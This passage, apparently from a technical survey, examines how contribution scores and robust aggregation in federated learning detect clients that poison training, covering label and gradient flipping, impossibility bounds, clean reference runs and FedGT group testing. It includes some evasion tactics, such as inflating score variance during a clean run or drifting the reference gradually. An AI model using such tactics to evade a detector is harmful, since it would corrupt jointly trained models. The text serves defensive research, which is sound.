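Suppose the server flags every client whose cosine score is below 0.15. In the experiment without an attacker, it would flag clients 3, 4 and 5, which are all honest. In the attack experiments, it would catch the gradient flipper, which scores 0.145, but miss the label flipper, which scores 0.188. Clients had equal data in the attack experiments but unequal data in the experiment without an attacker, so this comparison doesn't measure an error rate. It illustrates what can happen when an operator chooses a threshold on one federation and applies it to another.

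Moving the cut-off does not help. The server catches the label flipper only if the cut-off is above 0.188, but then it also flags client 1, leaving client 2 as the only honest client not flagged. It spares all five honest clients only if the cut-off is 0.054 or lower, and then it catches neither attacker.

Dividing each client's score by its share of the data solves part of the problem. If each client in the attack experiments held a fifth of the data, the gradient flipper's adjusted score is 0.725, below the lowest honest value in the table, 0.88. The label flipper's is 0.94, above the values of clients 1, 3, 4 and 5. A server that corrects for size could therefore detect a client that reverses its update, but it would still rank a label flipper above most of the honest clients with unusual data. The correction also relies on clients to report their dataset sizes truthfully, which Liu and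 colleagues call a strong assumption in discussing scores based on self-reported information. The server could instead compare each client's score with that client's score from a clean run, which does not require a single threshold for all clients.

These results fit with the test by Xhemrishi and colleagues, in which the cosine score identified attackers perfectly on IID data and much less accurately on a Dirichlet split. Pejo is an author of both papers, so the two findings are not fully independent.

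Liu and colleagues raised a more basic objection to similarity scores in 2021. When each client knows only part of the task, a client whose knowledge complements the others' is often more valuable than one that repeats what they know. A low cosine score could then belong to a Maverick.

### Labels that get steadily worse

Pejo and colleagues also tested whether the scores reflect gradual differences in data quality. All five clients had IID data, but the share of random labels rose in steps of a quarter, from none for client 1 to all for client 5. The scores under FedAvg were as follows.

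| Share of random labels | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine score | 0.215 | 0.213 | 0.206 | 0.193 | 0.173 |
| Shapley score | 0.203 | 0.193 | 0.197 | 0.218 | 0.189 |

The cosine score falls slowly at first as a client's share of random labels grows. Randomising a quarter of the labels lowers it by only 0.002, so mild damage would be hard to notice in a federation where clients also differ in other ways. Even the client with entirely random labels scored 0.173, slightly higher than the 0.170 scored by honest client 1 in the experiment with unequal data.

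The Shapley score did not track the amount of label noise. The client with 75% random labels had the highest score of the five, and Pejo and colleagues say the results appear arbitrary. With FedProx, a variant of FedAvg explained below, the client with perfect labels had the lowest score, 0.182, while the client with entirely random labels scored 0.201. The variation between runs was again about as large as the differences between clients. A server that excluded the lowest-scoring client could easily have removed the one with the best data.

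### The aggregation rule changes the scores

The experiments used four aggregation methods besides FedAvg, two of which are meant for honest clients that differ. FedProx adds a penalty to each client's training objective that grows with the squared distance between its model and the global model, which keeps clients from drifting apart. FedNova rescales the updates to account for differences in how much local training clients do.

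The other two, Krum and Zeno, are defences against malicious clients. Zeno tries each update separately on data that the server trusts, and gives it the score

$$\ell(w_t) - \ell(w_t + \Delta_k) - \rho\,\lVert \Delta_k \rVert^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the loss on the trusted data and $\rho$ sets the penalty for large updates. It then discards as many of the lowest-scoring updates as there may be malicious clients and averages the rest. Pejo and colleagues tuned both defences on the assumption that two of the five clients were malicious. If they kept this setting for the tests, Zeno averaged three updates in each round, and Krum judged each update by its distance to just one neighbour, since $5 - 2 - 2 = 1$.

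With unequal data, every client's average cosine score under FedProx and FedNova stayed within 0.001 of its FedAvg value. The paper also reports a typical difference of 0.17 for this setting, which is incompatible with the scores it lists for each client. The Shapley scores changed more. Under FedProx, client 5, which had the highest score under FedAvg, fell from 0.219 to 0.191, while client 2 rose from 0.187 to 0.215. However, a statistical comparison found no reliable difference for any of the five clients, so these changes may just be variation between runs.

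In the label-flipping experiment, Krum and Zeno, two defences against malicious clients, lowered the attacker's cosine score from 0.188 to 0.173 and 0.172, which makes the attacker easier to detect. But its Shapley score rose from 0.192 under FedAvg to 0.198 under Krum and 0.210 under Zeno, the highest of the five clients. Pejo and colleagues explain that a robust rule reduces the damage an attacker does, so a score based on damage to the resulting model penalises the attacker little. The explanation is plausible, but here too the statistical test found no significant change. It is safer to conclude that the Shapley score failed to identify the label flipper under any of the three rules than that robust rules raise an attacker's Shapley score.

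The aggregation rule had its clearest effect in the experiment with random labels. Under FedAvg, FedProx, FedNova and Zeno, the two clients with the most random labels had the lowest cosine scores. Under Krum they had the highest, at 0.219 for the client with 75% random labels and 0.212 for the one with 100%, against 0.188 for the client with perfect labels. Pejo and colleagues suspect that Krum had trouble choosing when most of the clients had bad data. Such a reversal is possible because Krum uses one client's update as the combined update, so the cosine score measures how closely each client's update resembles the one Krum picked. If Krum often picked one of the two worst clients, a client with good labels would look like the outlier.

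Some of the differences in clients' scores between rules may come from the training settings as well as the formulas for combining updates. Pejo and colleagues tuned the clients' learning rate and related settings separately for each method. They tuned on IID data for FedAvg, Krum and Zeno, and on highly uneven data for FedProx and FedNova.

Geimer and colleagues ran a larger test of eight aggregation rules, at their standard settings and with no attackers. They used three clients for CIFAR-10 and for a harder version with 100 classes, and five clients for two simpler image datasets. Because the clients had similar class mixes and reported their dataset sizes honestly, they took each client's share of the data as its correct score. On CIFAR-10, with strongly unequal dataset sizes and two local passes over the data per round, the worst-scored client's score differed from its data share by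 an average of 12.6 percentage points under FedAvg and 35.8 under Krum. Krum's scores as a whole were further from the data shares than if every client had received a third.

Aggregation rules that give similar results on average can still treat individual clients very differently. With three clients, Geimer and colleagues found cases where a client's share of the total reward differed by as much as 50 percentage points depending on the rule. They recommend that a federation study the stability of its scores before changing its aggregation rule. A detection threshold chosen under FedAvg may therefore not be valid under Krum, even if the clients and their data stay the same.

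Pejo and colleagues also found that participants can distort the scores on purpose, so the scores are not fully dependable even under a fixed rule.

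## Why an attacker and an honest client can have the same score

In tests by Pejo and colleagues, some honest clients still scored below an attacker after the cosine score was corrected for dataset size. A better score might separate attackers from honest clients more often, but no score can always do so. If an attacker trains on a dataset that an honest client could have held, it sends the same update that the honest client would have sent, so every score is the same for both.

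### One dataset, two explanations

Suppose that A, B and C from the earlier example are hospitals training a classifier for scans. In the honest world, C treats people in whom a faint shadow usually turns out to be an early tumour, so its doctors label such scans "malignant", while A and B label similar scans "benign". In the poisoned world, C's patients are like A's and B's, and someone at C changed those labels from "benign" to "malignant" before training. C's dataset is the same in both worlds, record for record, so its Shapley value is −0.067 in both.

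C then runs the same training on the same records and sends the same update. (Training picks its batches at random, so strictly, C's possible updates and their probabilities are the same.) A and B behave identically in both worlds, so the combined update, the next global model and every later round are also the same. The server calculates its scores from the updates, the global model and its validation set, which are the same in both worlds. C therefore gets the same leave-one-out score, Shapley value and cosine score in both, and a threshold or clustering step that takes these scores as input classifies C the same way.

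A detector flags C with the same probability in the poisoned world as in the honest one, so any increase in detection brings an equal increase in false alarms. The probability that a flag is correct therefore depends only on the base rate. If nine in ten hospitals that send such an update are honest, flagging them is wrong nine times in ten.

The argument assumes that the server receives nothing from C except its updates, that the server has no trusted information that would differ between the two worlds, and that the attacker follows the training procedure on its altered data, as in a label-flipping attack.

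### Whose patients are in the validation set

C's negative score also depends on which scans the server uses to measure accuracy. The earlier example used a validation set of patients like those of A and B. The table adds invented accuracies on correctly labeled scans from patients like C's.

| Clients in the group | Accuracy on patients like A's and B's | Accuracy on patients like C's |
|---|---|---|
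| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| A or B alone | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C alone | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| A and B | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| C with either A or B | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| All three | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| **C's Shapley value** | **−0.067** | **0.400** |

Accuracy on a mixed validation set is the weighted average of the two columns, and so is the Shapley value. With equal numbers of both kinds of patient, C scores 0.167, close to the 0.192 that A and B each get. C's score is positive when more than a seventh of the validation scans come from patients like its own.

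A higher score does not show that C is honest, however. If the server asks C for the extra scans and their labels, the score also rises in the poisoned world, because the server counts the flipped labels as correct. The server can tell the two worlds apart only if someone other than C establishes the true diagnoses of C's patients, for example from biopsies.

### What the tie costs the model

The same argument limits how good a model any training method can guarantee. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, observe that an unusual update may come from a malicious client or from one with rare and valuable data, and that the server cannot tell which. They use this to prove a lower bound on the model's error by constructing two sets of clients that look the same to the server.

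In a small case of their construction, five clients train a model with a single parameter $x$. Four clients have the loss $x^2/2$, with its minimum at $x=0$. The fifth has the loss $x^2/2 - \sqrt5\,x$, with its minimum at about 2.24. If all five are honest, the best shared model minimises their average loss, at $x=0.447$. If the fifth is an attacker that invented its loss, the best model for the other four is $x=0$. The five clients look the same to the server in both cases, so it must choose one $x$ for both. The safest choice is the midpoint, 0.224, where the loss is 0.025 above the best possible in either case. Any other choice makes this gap larger in one of the cases.

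In general, the unavoidable error is at least of the order

$$\frac{f}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu},$$

where $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious and $\mu$ measures how steeply the loss curves around its lowest point. $G^2$ measures data heterogeneity. It is an upper limit on the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean, a gradient being the vector of slopes that a client follows downhill in training. (Karimireddy and colleagues write $\zeta^2$ for it. Their proof also gives a constant twice as large as the example does, apparently because of a dropped factor of one half, but this does not affect the form of the bound.) The minimum error doubles if the share of attackers doubles or if $G^2$ does, and extra rounds of training do not reduce it.

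The bound concerns the model's quality, but it also rules out a perfect detector. A server with a perfect detector would drop the fifth client when it is malicious, keep it when it is honest, and reach the best model in both cases, which the bound shows is impossible.

Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, found that heterogeneity also lowers the number of attackers that any method can withstand. A fixed limit $G^2$ on disagreement does not hold even for simple linear regression, where clients can disagree more and more as the model moves away from its best value. Allouah and colleagues therefore let the limit grow with the slope of the honest clients' average loss:

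$$\frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert \nabla L_i(w) - \nabla L_H(w)\rVert^2 \;\le\; G^2 + B^2\,\lVert \nabla L_H(w)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $H$ is the set of honest clients, $L_i$ is client $i$'s loss, $L_H$ is their average loss and $\nabla$ denotes a gradient. At the best shared model the last term is zero, so $G$ limits the disagreement that remains there, while $B$ sets how fast disagreement can grow elsewhere. Under this condition, a method can guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$ only if

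$$\frac{f}{n} < \frac{1}{2+B^2} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \varepsilon \;\ge\; \frac{1}{8\mu}\cdot\frac{f}{n-(2+B^2)f}\,G^2 .$$

The method can tolerate any minority of attackers when $B=0$, but the limit is a quarter of the clients when $B^2=2$. For 20 clients, four of them malicious, and $G^2=\mu=1$, the minimum error is 0.042 when $B=0$ and 0.125 when $B^2=2$. At $B^2=3$, no guarantee is possible with four attackers.

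The proof again uses two scenarios that differ only in who is honest. One group of $f$ clients prefers a model at a distant point, another group of $f$ prefers one at zero, and the remaining clients only slightly prefer zero. The server does not know which group is malicious. With a rare disease, for example, most hospitals have almost no data and so only a weak preference. If a few hospitals do have data, an equal number of attackers can outvote them as easily as if no other hospital had taken part.

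Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) sharpen these limits in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*. They describe an aggregation rule by a number $\kappa$, which caps its squared error in estimating the honest average relative to the spread of the honest updates. They prove that an error of order $\kappa G^2/(1-\kappa B^2)$ can be unavoidable for any $\kappa$. No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $f/(n-2f)$, and at that value the expression becomes the one that Allouah and colleagues found. Ruan and colleagues also show that clients can remove the error due to random batches by sending running averages of their gradients, but not the error due to heterogeneity.

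More data per client only partly solves the problem. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) analyses regression in which clients' inputs are alike but the true relationship between input and output differs from client to client. There, $B^2$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$, where $\tau$ is the number of fresh examples each client uses per round, so large batches remove the extra restriction on the number of attackers. They do not remove an error proportional to $\kappa$ times the real differences between clients. In the hospital example, more records from C would show more precisely how C labels faint shadows, but not why it labels them that way.

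### Attacks that no honest dataset would produce

All these bounds describe the worst case, and many attackers are less careful. A client that multiplies its update by a hundred, or reverses it, does not look like a hospital with unusual patients. On this view, the tie in scores matters only when attackers imitate honest variation, and a server can catch the others.

The reply is strongest when honest clients all share the same best model, so that $G=0$. Attackers then generally cannot deviate without standing out, as Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy*. Karimireddy and colleagues make a related point about models large enough to fit every client's data at once. As such a model improves, the honest gradients all shrink towards zero, so an attacker whose gradients stay large becomes easier to detect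 late in training. This would help an honest hospital whose patients merely differ, but not the hospital in the example if its scans are indistinguishable from those that A and B label "benign", because no model can give the same scan two labels.

In a single round, a client that flips the sign of its update can send the same update as an honest client with different data. Suppose a logistic regression model gives some type of scan a probability $p$ of being malignant. If a client has labelled a share $q$ of its scans of this type "malignant", one training step on them moves the model in proportion to $q-p$. An honest client with $q=1$ pushes by $1-p$, and a sign flipper with the same data pushes by $-(1-p)$. An honest client with $q=2p-1$ would also push by $-(1-p)$. This share is 0 when $p=0.5$, 0.2 when $p=0.6$ and 0.8 when $p=0.9$. Once $p$ has reached 0.5, an honest dataset could therefore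 produce the flipped update in any single round. No fixed dataset could produce it in every round, because the share of malignant labels would have to rise as the model learns, but a server that looks at one round at a time misses this.

Comparing clients only with one another can also fail against sign flipping. Allouah and colleagues trained a digit classifier with ten honest clients, each holding examples of a single digit, and up to nine sign flippers. They averaged each update with its nearest neighbours, then applied one of four robust aggregation rules, including Krum and the median. All four failed once more than a quarter of the clients were malicious.

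An attacker can copy an honest client's update exactly, so no filter can separate the copy from the original by content. Karimireddy and colleagues had five of 25 clients send the same update as one chosen honest client, which gave that client's data too much weight. On non-IID digit images, accuracy fell to 37% under Krum and 64% under the median, while plain averaging still reached 93%. With IID data, every rule stayed above 90%.

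Checking whether an honest client could have sent an update may rule out few attacks. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, studied personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps its own model and a penalty ties it to the shared one. If the penalty grows with the square of the distance between the two models, any vector is a gradient that some local model could produce. If it grows roughly in proportion to the distance, the server can reject only gradients above a certain length. The researchers also proved that whenever an attacker can steer the shared model to a target by sending made-up gradients that converge, some poisoned dataset brings the model as close to that target as the attacker likes. The proof requires convex losses, in which every local minimum is a global one, so it does not cover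 neural networks. It also matches only the final model, not the updates along the way. A server might therefore still notice the made-up gradients, though it would have less to notice if the attacker used the poisoned dataset.

A better argument for not worrying about imitators is that imitation limits the damage they can do. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) considers clients that poison their labels but otherwise follow the training procedure, such as email users who mark spam as legitimate. These clients can distort the gradients only by a bounded amount. The paper proves that when honest clients' data differ enough, plain averaging comes within a constant factor of the lowest possible error and does better than leading robust rules. It also reports that LFighter, a label-flipping detector, works well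 only when clients' data are similar. An operator that cares only about average performance might reasonably leave label poisoners in. But a small drop in average performance can hide a severe drop for a single class, as it did for dogs in Tolpegin and colleagues' experiments.

### Information that breaks the tie

Once an attacker imitates an honest dataset, the server needs information from outside the current run. Trusted data are the most common source. On MNIST, according to *From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence*, standard aggregation rules are very vulnerable to backdoors unless the defence has a clean validation set on the server. Ruan and colleagues exclude methods based on trust scores from their analysis because these typically need such data. The trusted data must also cover honest clients with unusual data. FLTrust compares each client's update with one that the server trains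 on its own small dataset. In *KeTS*, Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) criticise it for misclassifying honest clients whose data are far from that set.

An audit can also tell the worlds apart, provided it checks the data against evidence outside the training file. Farhadkhani and colleagues point out that a poisoner can hand over its entire dataset, prove that it trained on it correctly, and still insist that the data are honest. At hospital C, an auditor would have to compare the labels with biopsy results or with the diagnoses that doctors recorded at the time. An outsider would then see records that federated learning was meant to keep private. Even this may not settle the matter where no independent truth exists, as in deciding which posts count as hate speech. Farhadkhani and colleagues also warn that discarding outliers can silence minorities.

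Two clients can send different updates and still get the same score, because one number leaves out most of what an update contains. If the server also scores each client on a second input, called a control input, the second score may tell them apart. It can't separate clients that send identical updates, because their second scores will also be the same.

An operator can compare a client with its own past behaviour without access to its data. KeTS compares each client's update with its previous one, in direction and size, and lowers the client's trust score when they differ. Gangwal and colleagues reason that honest clients keep pulling the model towards their own data, however unusual, while attackers that recalculate the most damaging update each round change erratically. Attackers that flip signs or labels consistently do not change erratically, so the paper proposes an extension for these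 attacks. Comparison with the past also fails if C poisoned its data before the first round, because there is no honest behaviour to compare with. A clean reference run can provide that behaviour, if the operator has good reason to trust C during the run. C's score of −0.067 would then be unremarkable if C had scored about the same in the clean run, and worth investigating if C had scored 0.2.

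## How to run and use a clean reference

In a clean reference run, the operator trusts every client to be honest and records each client's score to compare with that client's later scores. If a client begins to poison the model, its score should move away from the clean one, provided the score responds to the attack.

### Recording the reference

The comparison works only if nothing else that affects the scores has changed. The later run needs the same clients with the same data, the same starting model and number of rounds, and the same aggregation rule, validation set and score. The validation set is easy to overlook. In *Federated Art Chase*, one model got 97.50% of images right on one test set and 97.66% on another, because the images and the resizing method differed. When three of the ten clients planted a backdoor, final accuracy fell by only 0.30 percentage points, so changing the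 test set could hide about half of such a drop.

The amount of data matters too, at least for the cosine score. Pejo and colleagues report that this score mostly follows each client's share of the data. If the client with 6.1% of the images doubled its collection, its share would rise to 11.5% and its score would nearly double without any attack.

Training and the sampling of joining orders are partly random, so one clean run does not show how much a score varies by itself. The operator repeats the run $n$ times and calculates a mean $\bar x_k$ and a standard deviation $s_k$ for each client $k$. If a client's scores are roughly normally distributed, its score in one further honest run will fall, with 95% probability, in the band

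$$\bar x_k \;\pm\; t_{n-1}\, s_k \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}} .$$

Here $t_{n-1}$ is the 97.5th percentile of Student's t-distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which allows for the error in estimating the standard deviation from only a few runs. The $1/n$ allows for the error in the mean. With ten repeats, $t_9 = 2.262$ and the band is 2.37 standard deviations on either side. Three repeats give 4.97, five give 3.04 and twenty give 2.14, so using more than ten narrows the band only a little.

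Ten repeats are too few to check whether the scores are normally distributed. An operator who does not want to assume this can instead flag a client when its later score falls outside the range of its clean scores. With $n$ repeats, an honest client then has a $2/(n+1)$ chance of a false alarm, which is 18% for ten repeats and 5% for 39.

The repeats should also vary in the ways that later runs will. In *Detect & Score*, Xhemrishi and colleagues kept the data splits fixed and repeated the training ten times, which is the right design for comparing methods. But the spread across those repeats reflects the randomness of training, not the usual changes in a hospital's records. Operators who retrain every month on fresh data would therefore get bands that are too narrow. They would do better to build the reference from several months that they have reason to trust.

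The running time depends on the model. In *Federated Art Chase*, the clients train only the last layer of an otherwise frozen network, and 50 rounds for all ten simulated clients took 12.55 seconds, so ten repeats would take about two minutes. Hospitals that train a large network from scratch would have to complete the full training ten times before they could use the model.

### Comparing a later run client by client

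Pejo and colleagues' experiment with five honest clients and unequal data can serve as a reference because they repeated it ten times and reported the mean and spread of each client's cosine score. The later scores in the table are invented. The last two columns exclude client 1 and show each other client's share of the remaining total.

| Client | Clean score | Later score | Change | Clean share without client 1 | Later share without client 1 |
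|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.170 | 0.120 | −0.050 | | |
| 2 | 0.556 | 0.590 | +0.034 | 0.671 | 0.670 |
| 3 | 0.128 | 0.136 | +0.008 | 0.154 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.054 | 0.057 | +0.003 | 0.065 | 0.065 |
| 5 | 0.091 | 0.097 | +0.006 | 0.110 | 0.110 |

A server that flags every score below 0.06 would flag client 4, which has the least data, in both the clean run and the later one. Client 1 is in the middle of the later list, so any cut-off high enough to flag it would also flag clients 4 and 5.

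Each client's score can now be compared with its own clean score. The printed standard deviations are at most 0.001, and using 0.001 for every client gives a band of ±0.0024. Client 1's score has fallen by 0.050, about twenty times that. The other four scores have also left their bands, because the scores must add up to 1 and what client 1 lost went to the others. The last two columns remove this effect by leaving out client 1. There, clients 2 to 5 have the same proportions to one another as before, to within 0.001, so a change in client 1 alone explains the whole table. Leaving out any other client does not produce such a match.

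Client 1's score has fallen by a third relative to the others, which is a realistic drop for an attack. In the experiments with equal data, the client that reversed its gradients scored 32% below the honest clients, while the client that flipped labels scored only 7% below them. If label flipping had the same effect on client 1, its score would fall from 0.170 to about 0.160. No cut-off could single out client 1, because its score would still be well above the clean scores of clients 3, 4 and 5, but the fall would be about four times the width of the band.

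Storing the scores before any rescaling is simpler and sometimes necessary. Xhemrishi and colleagues subtract the lowest client's score from everyone's, then divide by the sum. Clients A, B and C in the earlier example would then score 0.5, 0.5 and 0. If C's Shapley value dropped from −0.067 to −0.5, the rescaled scores would stay the same, and the comparison would miss the change.

Even with raw scores, one client's poisoning can affect other clients' scores. Client 2 supplies about half of the combined update, so if it started to poison the model, the honest clients' cosine scores would fall too. If several clients leave their bands at once, a single large client may therefore be the cause.

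A clean reference helps much less with the Shapley score, which is noisier. Client 1's clean Shapley score was 0.201 with a standard deviation of 0.022, so its band runs from 0.149 to 0.253, and a fall of 0.050 would go unnoticed. Repeating the later run ten times as well would narrow the band for the difference between the two averages to about ±0.021, which is still about as wide as the whole gap between the gradient flipper and the honest clients in the attack experiments.

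### How many false alarms to expect

A 95% band gives each honest client a 5% chance of a false alarm in every comparison. With 20 honest clients and independent scores, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} = 0.64 .$$

Retraining every month with 20 clients means 240 comparisons a year. At a 5% false-alarm rate, that produces about 12 false alarms if every client is honest. If one client is an attacker and the comparison always catches it, the 19 honest clients still produce 0.95 false alarms per run on average, so nearly half of all flags are wrong.

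The usual correction divides the 5% among the clients, so each of 20 clients is tested at 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm in a run below 5%, whether or not the scores are independent. With ten clean repeats, the band widens from 2.37 to about 4.3 standard deviations. This barely affects detection with the cosine score, since client 1's fall of 0.050 is still more than ten times the new band of ±0.0043. For the Shapley score, the band becomes ±0.095, nearly half of client 1's clean score, so hardly any attack would be detected.

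The errors also persist, because every later run uses the same reference. A client that happened to score high in the clean runs will score near the bottom of its band every month afterwards, so two alarms for the same client are weaker evidence than two alarms from independent tests.

### Two experiments that began without an attacker

Two studies from 2026 ran an attack-free stage before adding attackers. In *Federated Art Chase*, ten clients refined a model that recognises sketches. Each held between 1,015 and 1,890 drawings from seven to ten of the ten classes, in uneven proportions. Suns made up 35% of one client's drawings and smiley faces 39% of another's. After 50 clean rounds, accuracy on the clients' own training data had risen from 90.34% to 91.49%, and accuracy on the common test set was almost unchanged (97.66% to 97.64%).

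For each kind of attack, the study included a control run with no attackers. In the label-flipping control, the model mistook three of 500 circles for donuts, a rate of 0.60%. It made the same number of these mistakes when five of the ten clients relabelled all their circles as donuts. Without the control, a reader might have taken the 0.60% for a small success. Those five clients had half of the weight in the average but only 21% of the circles. When all ten clients attacked, accuracy fell 9.70 points below the control. Circles make up a tenth of the test images, so this is the loss one would expect if the model missed almost every circle and nothing else.

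The study does not compute contribution scores. The closest measure is FLTrust's trust score, the cosine between a client's update and the server's own. Without attackers, the ten clients averaged 0.384. With three label flippers, the attackers averaged 0.227 and the honest clients 0.413. The attackers were clients 4, 5 and 8, and client 4 has all the smiley faces. If these three already had low trust scores in the clean run, part of the gap comes from their data. Checking this would take each client's score from the clean run, but the paper reports only group averages. The study also ran each configuration only once, so the gap cannot be compared with the variation between runs.

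Muallem, Kausar and colleagues (2026), in *BRFID*, studied three organisations that jointly trained a detector for attacks on computer networks. Each client trained 100 decision trees on its own traffic, and the server combined all 300 by vote. One client reversed the labels on a share of its training data so that attack traffic could pass as harmless. The table gives accuracy on a test set shared by all three clients.

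| Share of labels reversed | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled model | 0.9996 | 0.9994 | 0.9994 | 0.9996 |
| Attacker's own trees | 0.9996 | 0.9982 | 0.9765 | 0.8433 |

An operator who watched only the pooled model would miss the attack, because 200 honest trees outvote 100 bad ones. The attacker's own trees get steadily worse, which the operator can see by comparing them with the clean run. Muallem and colleagues conclude that the server could flag the client once it reverses 40% of its labels. At 20%, the client's accuracy is 0.0014 below its level in the clean run. The three clients' accuracies already differed by 0.0007 in the clean run, though each was measured on its own test set, and a single simulation isn't enough to tell how much of the 0.0014 is chance.

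The last figure in the table, 84% accuracy for the attacker's model, is surprisingly high. If a client flips a random 60% of its labels in a two-class problem, most examples of both classes carry the wrong label, and a model trained on them should be wrong more often than right. The high accuracy suggests that the flipping worked differently from the printed formula. The direction of the effect is plausible, but the numbers are a poor guide to how large a drop to expect elsewhere.

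Muallem and colleagues do not compute contribution scores either, but their figures suggest how such scores would behave. A leave-one-out score would probably stay near zero, since the pooled model was as accurate with 100 bad trees as with none. A Shapley value would fall, because with three clients the group containing only the attacker has a weight of one third. The drop from 0.9996 to 0.8433 would lower the attacker's value by about 0.05 from this group alone. FedAvg may behave differently, because it averages parameters, so honest clients cannot outvote a bad one. Muallem and colleagues plan to test that next.

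### Who vouches for the clean run

The server cannot tell from the scores alone whether the reference was clean. Someone has to check this another way, for example by supervising how each site prepares its data or by comparing a sample of labels with independent records. Suppose client 1 was already poisoning the model during the reference run and scored 0.120. As long as it continued, its score would stay at 0.120 and the server would not detect the poisoning. If it later stopped, its score would rise to 0.170 and the server would flag it by mistake.

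An attacker that behaves honestly during the clean run does not spoil it. The attacker's band then describes honest behaviour, so a later attack shows up as a change. Good behaviour in the clean run does not prove that a client will stay honest. A more careful attacker could widen its band by sending deliberately erratic updates from one repeat of the clean run to the next. If this raised client 1's standard deviation from below 0.001 to 0.02, its band would be ±0.047, and its score could later fall to 0.125 unnoticed. The operator can guard against this by comparing the clients' standard deviations as well as their means, since a client twenty times as variable as its peers needs an explanation.

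Attackers can also change tactics later, which *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (2026) describes as particularly hard for detection methods. If the operator regularly refreshes the reference to keep up with honest changes, such an attacker can poison a little more each time, stay within the current band, and gradually shift the reference. Comparing scores with both the original and the current reference catches this, but honest clients also drift out of the original band. Keeping the scored rounds secret also helps. Xhemrishi and colleagues point out that clients who cannot talk to each other do not know when the server is testing, so an attacker cannot behave well just for the test.

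A client that joins later has no history, and its arrival changes everyone else's scores. If a sixth client joined the five in the example and took a tenth of the total, client 2's score would drop from 0.556 to 0.500 and client 1's from 0.170 to 0.153, far outside their bands. The operator needs a new reference run whenever the membership changes, and must also vouch for the newcomer. *GShield*, one of several less demanding substitutes for a clean run, learns what normal updates look like from clusters of the clients' own updates.

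### Changes with an innocent cause

Honest clients change too. A hospital buys a new scanner, hires staff who label borderline cases differently, or takes over the patients of a clinic that has closed. A sensor that fails and reports the same value for weeks can damage an update as much as a deliberate attack. In each case the client's score leaves its band because something did change, so the comparison has worked correctly.

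The literature often calls both kinds of cause poisoning. *Privacy Preserving Machine Learning Workflow* (2026) distinguishes intentional poisoning from unintentional poisoning, which includes labelling errors and shifts in a client's data. It proposes a way for the server to detect these shifts without seeing the data, and to drop the client from training in the round where they appear. Dropping the client may well be right for the model, unless the shift has made the client a Maverick, with data that no other client holds.

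Another client can also cause the change in a client's score. Pejo and colleagues designed an attack called Targeted Decrease, in which one client builds its update to lower a chosen rival's score while keeping the model's loss nearly the same. They tested it with five clients on tabular data and images of clothing, comparing each attacked round with the same round without the attack. When clients' data differed, the victim's score changed significantly in every case. The attacker needs a few per cent of the validation set and must see the other clients' updates before the server combines them, so this is close to a worst case.

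An operator with a clean reference would see the victim's score fall and might accuse the victim. The reference also offers some protection, because the attacker's own score fell further than the victim's in all the tests. Repeating the attack over many rounds made the model's loss grow without limit, which is easy to notice. Pejo and colleagues could compare a round with its own attack-free version because they ran a simulation. A real operator can only judge a change against the spread between separate runs, so they would detect less.

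Scores can also rise above their bands. In another attack in the same paper, a client that knows the whole validation set builds its update to do well on it. This raises both the client's score and the model's quality by the agreed measure. Pejo and colleagues question whether this should count as an attack, and say that the client deserves the higher score.

### When the server sees only sums

Under secure aggregation, the server cannot record individual scores in a clean run or later. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2023) recovers part of the information with group testing, a method for finding a few infected people in a large population by pooling their samples. The server assigns clients to overlapping groups, and secure aggregation runs separately within each group. The server sees one combined model per group and tests each for signs of poisoning.

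FedGT's smallest example has five clients and two groups. Clients 1, 2 and 4 form the first group, and clients 2, 3 and 5 form the second. If only the first group looks bad, client 2 is cleared because it is also in the second group, and the suspects are clients 1 and 4. If both look bad, either client 2 alone or one client from each group could be responsible. Since the tests are sometimes wrong, FedGT assumes a 5% error rate and calculates, for each client, how probable the results would be if it were malicious and if it were honest.

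In the main experiments, 15 clients form eight groups of four. The server cannot combine the eight sums to get one that covers fewer than four clients, so the privacy equals that of secure aggregation among four clients instead of 15. Smaller groups would identify attackers more accurately but reveal more about each client. The design handles up to five attackers. With more than five, the chance that every group contains an attacker exceeds 20%, and when that happens the server learns nothing about who is honest.

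The server tests each group's model on 100 labelled images, sorts the groups into clusters and treats only the best-performing cluster as clean. In a CIFAR-10 experiment, five clients relabelled horses as deer. Without a defence, the final model mistook 38% of horses for deer. One version of FedGT, which weighs missed attackers and false alarms equally, reduced this to 5%, close to the 4% that the server would reach if it knew the attackers. But it also excluded honest clients, and overall accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 80.5% if the server knew the attackers.

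Xhemrishi and colleagues also ran FedGT with no attackers, which shows its effect on honest clients. They used photographs of skin lesions, which differ between clients because they come from different imaging systems. The undefended model mistook 26% of melanomas for harmless moles, compared with 16% under FedGT. The likely reason is that the server excluded honest clients with extreme data, as the paper describes for this dataset, so a federation that treated exclusion as proof of poisoning would have accused innocent hospitals. In the same run, the version that weighs both errors equally lowered the accuracy averaged over all classes from 63.3% to 60.7%.

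*Detect & Score*, which two of the FedGT researchers wrote with Pejo, repeats the tests in every round after the first and adds a simpler way of scoring. The server compares pairs of groups within a round and between neighbouring rounds, then adds or subtracts points for every member of a group depending on how much the group's model improved. The groups change between rounds, and each client's points over 20 rounds add up to its score. The table gives the F1-score for data that differ between clients.

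| Data | Method | 1 attacker | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
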